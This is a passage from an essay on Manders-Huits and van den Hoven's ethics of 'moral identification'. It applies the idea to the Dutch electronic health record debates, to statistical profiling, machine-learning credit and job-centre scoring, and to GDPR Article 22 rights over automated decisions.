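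Control over information may still be too narrow an idea. Susser, an American philosopher, argues in *Information Privacy and Social Self-Authorship* that information technology makes it hard to know when others are forming impressions of us, and gives them tools to do so without our involvement. A person could decide carefully what to reveal and still have no part in how others interpret it. Recognition, as Manders-Huits and van den Hoven describe it, would at least require someone to tell her that others are forming an impression of her.

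### The Dutch health record

In their running example, Manders-Huits and van den Hoven ask that patients be "notified and/or asked for their consent" when someone adds or processes data. They also want patients to be able to see what their records contain, understand what might follow from sharing that information, and authorise and correct entries "when and where appropriate". Manders-Huits and van den Hoven worry about labels such as "depressed", "unstable", "quarrelsome" and "promiscuous", as well as risk categories for particular diseases.

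The "and/or" matters because a patient whose consent is required can stop the entry from being shared, while one who only receives a notice can object afterwards. The right to correct would not help a patient who was accurately diagnosed as "depressed" in 2007 and has since recovered, because the entry contains no error. A right to authorise the entry would let her say whether it should still represent her, but the authors do not explain what happens if she refuses. A doctor can hardly delete an honest diagnosis on request, since a colleague prescribing medicine may need it. The record could instead show the date of the diagnosis and the patient's own comment.

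Dutch politicians argued mainly about consent and security. In 2010 the senator and medical ethicist Heleen Dupuis called the consent procedure inadequate for people who refused to have their data included, in a motion listed in the voting record of the Eerste Kamer (2010), the Dutch Senate. In February 2011 the health minister offered patients more control in a letter to the Eerste Kamer (2011). From May, they would be able to specify, online or on paper, that only certain providers could see their data, for example their own general practitioner, the local out-of-hours service and their own pharmacy. This was audience segregation in Goffman's sense. It let patients decide who would read the word "unstable" in their records, but gave them no influence over whether it was there.

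The trade magazine Computable (2011) reported that at the end of March senators were still asking whether patients would take part unless they refused or would have to consent first. On 5 April the Senate rejected the bill, as the minister acknowledged in the Eerste Kamer's *Brief van de minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2011). The vote was unanimous, and according to Computable the senators thought the design was not secure enough. They also passed a motion to stop further development of the National Switch Point.

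Private associations of care providers took over the switch point in 2012 and kept it running, but only for patients who had given consent. In 2023 the Senate unanimously backed a law that makes electronic exchange of care data compulsory. Computable described the law as an attempt to standardise language and technology so that different systems can communicate.

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation on sharing health data, is changing the consent rules again. It came into force on 26 March 2025, and its duties apply in stages from the first quarter of 2027, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Brief van minister van Langdurige Zorg, Jeugd en Sport* (2026). The regulation lets each country decide whether patients may opt out of having their data made available for care. A Dutch government explanation in Officiële bekendmakingen, the state's official publications, defines "making available"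 as preparing data for possible future use. Such an opt-out reverses the rule that the switch point had followed since 2012, because patients who do nothing are included.

According to a 2025 ministerial letter to the Eerste Kamer, the regulation also promotes the use in research, policy and innovation of data that cannot be traced to individuals. Manders-Huits and van den Hoven would want consent for this use as well.

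In January 2026 the minister announced a service that should give patients better access by letting them see all the electronic health data about them in one place, wherever in the Dutch care system it was held. The letter in Officiële bekendmakingen shows that the ministry was still working out the service's form. Under the European regulation, patients will also be able to add information to their own records, marked as theirs, though they cannot change what a professional has written. A doctor who finds the word "unstable" could then read the patient's comment on it in the same file.

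## From stored records to predicted behaviour, 2008 to 2026

A prediction is harder to dispute than a recorded judgement. A patient who finds the word "unstable" in her file can reply that the doctor misjudged her, but if a bank estimates that she has a 30 per cent chance of defaulting on a loan, she cannot point to an event that it recorded wrongly, because the figure comes from the behaviour of other people who resemble her. In *The Person as Risk, The Person at Risk*, van den Hoven and Manders-Huits applied moral identification to descriptions of this kind. The abstract is undated, but it mentions moral identification as a term they had already coined.

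### Persons as risks

Police forces, insurers and marketers often describe people by probabilities, such as the chance that someone will commit a crime, have an accident or like a product. Van den Hoven and Manders-Huits explain the origins of this habit using the work of the Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking, who wrote about "making up people". On Hacking's account, when experts began to class people as repeat offenders or bad credit risks, they gave those people new ways to act and to think of themselves, rather than just naming groups that already existed. Hacking also documented how thinking in probabilities spread over the past two centuries. Manders-Huits gives the example of Adolphe Quetelet, a nineteenth-century statistician who invented the "average man" and treated actual people as deviations from him.

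Van den Hoven and Manders-Huits argue that these two developments together led organisations to see people as collections of categories and probabilities. They call this view "fundamentally incomplete" because it leaves out that people act on moral reasons and present themselves to others. Suppose a prisoner has promised his daughter that he will not steal again. A parole board that estimates his chance of reoffending only from his age and past convictions does not take the promise into account.

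A statistician could reply that many men make such promises, that some break them, and that the estimate already reflects how often this happens. She could also add "has promised a relative" to the model if it improved the predictions. The promise would then count as a sign of what the man will do, as his age does. But unlike his age, the promise gives him a reason to act. He still has to decide whether to act on it, and someone who knows him can remind him of it. Van den Hoven and Manders-Huits's objection is therefore convincing where the outcome depends on what a person decides, but much less so against a doctor who estimates a patient's risk of an inherited disease.

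Van den Hoven and Manders-Huits call statistical profiles "extremely useful for scientific purposes" and mention epidemiology and social research. They object when organisations use the same categories as a grid for dealing with individuals, whose identities then become "fossilized". Their objection cannot be only that profiles are incomplete, since every description of a person leaves something out.

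### The supermarket card

The joint paper in Huits's thesis includes an invented example of this. A single woman in her early thirties lends her supermarket discount card, as she often does, to the customer ahead of her at the checkout, who is buying nappies and has forgotten her own card. The supermarket classes the woman as a young mother and sends her advertisements for baby products, which do not particularly bother her. She becomes annoyed when other organisations approach her on the same basis, such as a bank agent offering a family savings account. The authors think the matter becomes serious, and possibly discriminatory, once the profile keeps her from products or options she would otherwise have had.

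The supermarket has clearly made a mistake, but it is hard to say where. The purchase record is accurate, because someone did buy nappies with her card. If the profile states only a probability, it may be accurate too. Suppose, to invent a figure, that 90 per cent of people whose cards show regular purchases of nappies have a small child. The woman belongs to that group and is one of the 10 per cent who do not. A right to correct false entries would not help her, because there would be none. The record omits that she handed over the card out of kindness, and the supermarket took the purchases as evidence that she was a mother.

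Now suppose she does have a baby, so the profile is right. If the bank hides its business loans from mothers, the authors' arguments about harm and injustice already explain what is wrong. Walzer's argument about separate spheres may also explain why the supermarket should not have passed the profile to a bank. But only moral identification explains a further complaint. She may have gone to the bank as someone who wanted to start a company and found that it had already decided to deal with her as a mother, without giving her a say in whether that true description should represent her there.

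In a single conversation this is a small wrong, since shop assistants routinely guess things about their customers. It is more serious when she cannot see the guess, and when the next organisation receives it as a fact. The authors cautiously conclude that the data subject "ought ideally to be involved" once someone applies a general profile to her, especially if others may later use the information for different purposes.

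### Practical and moral identity

In a chapter that she also published as a journal article in 2010, Huits described the problem as a conflict between two ideas of identity. Practical identity is the administrative kind that organisations use to recognise someone. Moral identity includes the descriptions that other people have of her, but also how she understands herself, how she feels about it and how she wants to live. Huits borrows a comparison from George Herbert Mead. Children at play make up their roles and change them as they go along, whereas in a game they have to follow rules that others set. Administration needs the fixed rules of a game, but people also need room to play. (Huits does not use the terms consistently. Elsewhere in the chapter she follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard and uses "practical identity" for the single identity in which a person combines all her roles.)

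One source of conflict is what Manders-Huits calls "computational reductionism". Computers reduce people to figures, such as a thief who is "78% recidivist", and she thought they could not consider context, motives or a person's own explanation. This part of the argument has dated, because language models can now process a written explanation. A bank could give one every applicant's letter about their missed payments, but the applicants might still have no say in what the bank concluded. The complaint about self-presentation has therefore lasted better than the complaint about missing information.

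Stored information also persists, like the job applicant's old videos. Huits quotes the Dutch jurist Ybo Buruma, who called privacy "the right to change, to reform your ways".

Finally, labels can change the people they describe, an idea that Hacking called "dynamic nominalism". Huits imagines a woman who learns from a test that she has a high chance of developing breast cancer. She may begin to think of herself as a future patient and hesitate to invest in a new home or plan a journey. Huits also mentions a real case in which doctors wrongly told several healthy Dutch people that they had Alzheimer's disease, and some sold their houses as a result. The case shows that people act on labels, but it is weak evidence about consumer profiles, because a doctor's diagnosis has far more authority than an advertisement for nappies.

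A profile can also influence people who do not know about it. Manders-Huits quotes the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig on a cycle in which a system fits people into a pattern and then offers them options that reinforce it. A bookshop that shows a customer only thrillers will sell her more thrillers, which strengthens its profile of her as a thriller reader. Telling her about the profile would help her escape this cycle, but the woman in the cancer example came to see herself differently because she was told her risk. Designers deciding whether to show people their profiles therefore have to weigh the influence of a hidden profile against that of a visible one.

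### Building the idea into software

Huits suggested that people should be able to endorse, adjust and shape their profiles. She also proposed notifying them when an organisation requests or exchanges their data, and displaying "identicons", small on-screen icons showing where the information about them came from. (In the summary of her thesis, the icons instead show how much data has built up about a user.) If an icon next to the bank's offer had pointed to the discount card, the woman at the supermarket could have worked out what had happened and removed "young mother" from her profile.

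Editable profiles are less suitable for credit, since many applicants would remove their missed payments. Manders-Huits's principle of minimalism avoids this problem by limiting what organisations record. She gives the example of a Dutch referral index for young people at risk, which tells care providers that someone else is involved with the same adolescent without storing everything in a central, permanent file. But minimalism conflicts with her suggestion that users should be able to add to a profile they consider insufficient.

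Manders-Huits doubted that value sensitive design, as its founders had formulated it, could deliver features like these. The method combines analysis of the values at stake, research into what the people affected think, and work on the technology itself. She objected that it had no clear way to identify the people affected and did not explain how survey results should inform the analysis of values. In one survey of web users, 67 per cent feared security problems and 49 per cent feared privacy problems. Manders-Huits pointed out that these figures are hard to use without knowing what the respondents meant by security and privacy.

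Manders-Huits's more serious objection was that a survey can establish what people value but not what they ought to value. The method also gave designers no principle for choosing between conflicting values. She therefore wanted each project to adopt an explicit ethical theory and include a "values advocate" who would point out the moral choices in a design.

The objection matters for moral identification because of the patient who has come to agree with doctors that she is hysterical. A survey would record no complaint from her. A values advocate could object on her behalf, but would then be claiming to understand her situation better than she does, which is awkward for a theory that requires epistemic modesty. Manders-Huits also leaves each project to choose its ethical theory, so designers with different theories could still build very different systems.

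Manders-Huits and the privacy researcher Michael Zimmer had each tried to work with designers outside the university, and described the results as discouraging. Zimmer approached engineers developing safety systems that let cars exchange data with each other and with roadside equipment. He warned them that others could use the data to track drivers. Some engineers thought encryption was enough protection, while others dismissed the threat. They reportedly rejected some privacy measures as too expensive or inefficient, and working groups cancelled planned workshops on privacy.

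Manders-Huits joined a team of ethicists advising on software that would let organisations share customer profiles. A film rental company, for example, could use a customer's profile from an online bookshop to predict what they might want to watch. The ethicists struggled to turn their principles into specifications the programmers could build. New managers later dropped the ethical work to get the project back on schedule.

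Huits and Zimmer noted that the successful projects had come from academic teams already committed to designing for values. Two cases described by their own participants cannot show that ethicists usually fail in industry. But Huits's project was building the kind of system that moral identification is about, and more patient managers would not have solved the problem with the specifications.

### Profiles in machine learning

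Later writers have described similar conflicts in systems that learn from data. Smith (2020), in *Corporatised Identities ≠ Digital Identities*, distinguishes the identities people perform on social media from the "corporatised identities" platforms infer to sell advertising. Smith cites Huits's article on practical and moral identity for the point that platforms build these profiles by comparing many people. The article directly influenced Smith's description of how profiling works, but the citation does not concern the requirement of moral identification.

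Smith also gives a reason to revise the worry about fossilised identities. Platforms constantly redraw their categories as new data come in, so they may class the same user as male today and female tomorrow. A label may change before the user learns of it and can dispute it.

Bjerring and Busch (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and identity*, explain more fully what a machine learning system represents. It treats each person as a point in a space with many dimensions, one for each property, such as income or the number of overdue bills. It then estimates what this person will do from what it has learned about people with similar values. Bjerring and Busch call the result the "statistical individual", which consists of the properties that place someone in a group and the further properties that the system infers from membership of that group.

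In their main example, a bank refuses a man a loan because people with his history of overdue bills tend to default. He sees those bad years as the time when he learned to handle money. He and the bank agree about his past but disagree about how likely he is to default. The bank could fairly reply that many applicants would tell the same story and that it has to decide whom to believe. It could at least test his account by looking at how he has paid his bills since.

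The example is close to van den Hoven and Manders-Huits's complaint that profiles leave out how people see what they have done. Bjerring and Busch cite neither of them, although they do cite another article from the same journal issue as Manders-Huits's.

Bjerring and Busch add a class of properties that people would not recognise as relevant to who they are. ASTA, a Danish job centre algorithm no longer in use, estimated a person's risk of long-term unemployment from about 50 properties. These included whether the person accepted text messages from the job centre, the average time of day of their meetings, and the longitude of their home. Lenders can also use data about how people use their phones. As a rough test, Bjerring and Busch suggest asking whether a property would belong in the relevant part of someone's autobiography. Few people would mention how long they charge their phones when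 describing their finances.

Such properties create a problem that van den Hoven and Manders-Huits did not discuss. A patient can accept or reject the word "unstable", but a jobseeker can hardly identify with a longitude, and letting him edit it would make no sense. But the autobiography test is too broad as a test of wrongdoing. Most people would leave their cholesterol level out of their life story, yet a doctor may have good reason to prescribe a drug because of it, and the patient can accept this once the doctor explains the connection. With phone charging, the only explanation may be that it improved the predictions.

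### What users want to know

Engelmann, Scheibe and colleagues (2022), in *Social Media Profiling Continues to Partake in the Development of Formalistic Self-Concepts*, start from philosophical theories on which people must be able to justify and control essential parts of their idea of themselves. They used short descriptions of situations to survey 368 people about the claims that social media platforms make about their users' identities in profiles of this kind.

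The respondents believed platforms could judge essential aspects of their identity accurately, but they preferred privacy to accuracy. They strongly wanted to see and understand the platforms' claims about them, and to compare those claims with their own view of themselves. They said they would correct wrong claims but showed no clear motivation to manage them. This supports Huits's idea of letting people see and correct their profiles more than her hope that people would actively shape them.

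Engelmann and colleagues recognised that transparency might backfire if people who see how a machine interprets them come to adopt that interpretation. Their respondents did not strongly believe that this would happen to them. This is only modestly reassuring, because people may be poor judges of what influences them, and the cycle that Lessig described does not depend on anyone believing a profile.

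### Rights over automated decisions

European law gives people some of the involvement that van den Hoven and Manders-Huits asked for. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, "express his or her point of view" and contest the decision.

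The phrase is very close to Williams's demand that we try to see a label from the labelled person's point of view. The 1995 Directive already contained a similar right. The joint paper in Huits's thesis quotes the Directive's definition of personal data but does not discuss this right, though the right would have supported its argument.

Two judgments of the EU Court of Justice have made the right more useful. The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had led a lender to refuse someone a loan. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could argue that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions.

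In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit firm had actually used the data to reach its result. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but the firm could explain how far different data would have changed the outcome. A firm that wants to protect a trade secret has to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

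Suppose a bank's software relies heavily on the "young mother" profile and refuses the woman from the supermarket a loan. She could now find out that the nappies counted against her, explain that she had lent someone her card, and ask an employee to reconsider. This largely meets the demand for recognition, but not the demands for understanding or endorsement.

Article 22 would probably not cover the baby advertisements, because their effects are too slight, but a separate rule lets the customer object to profiling for direct marketing, and the supermarket must then stop. Article 22 also does not apply when an employee genuinely weighs a score against other evidence before deciding. Even where it does apply, the right to be heard is less useful when the prediction rests on properties like those in ASTA. A jobseeker who learned that the longitude of his home had raised his risk score could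 contest the decision, but he might have nothing to say about the longitude itself.
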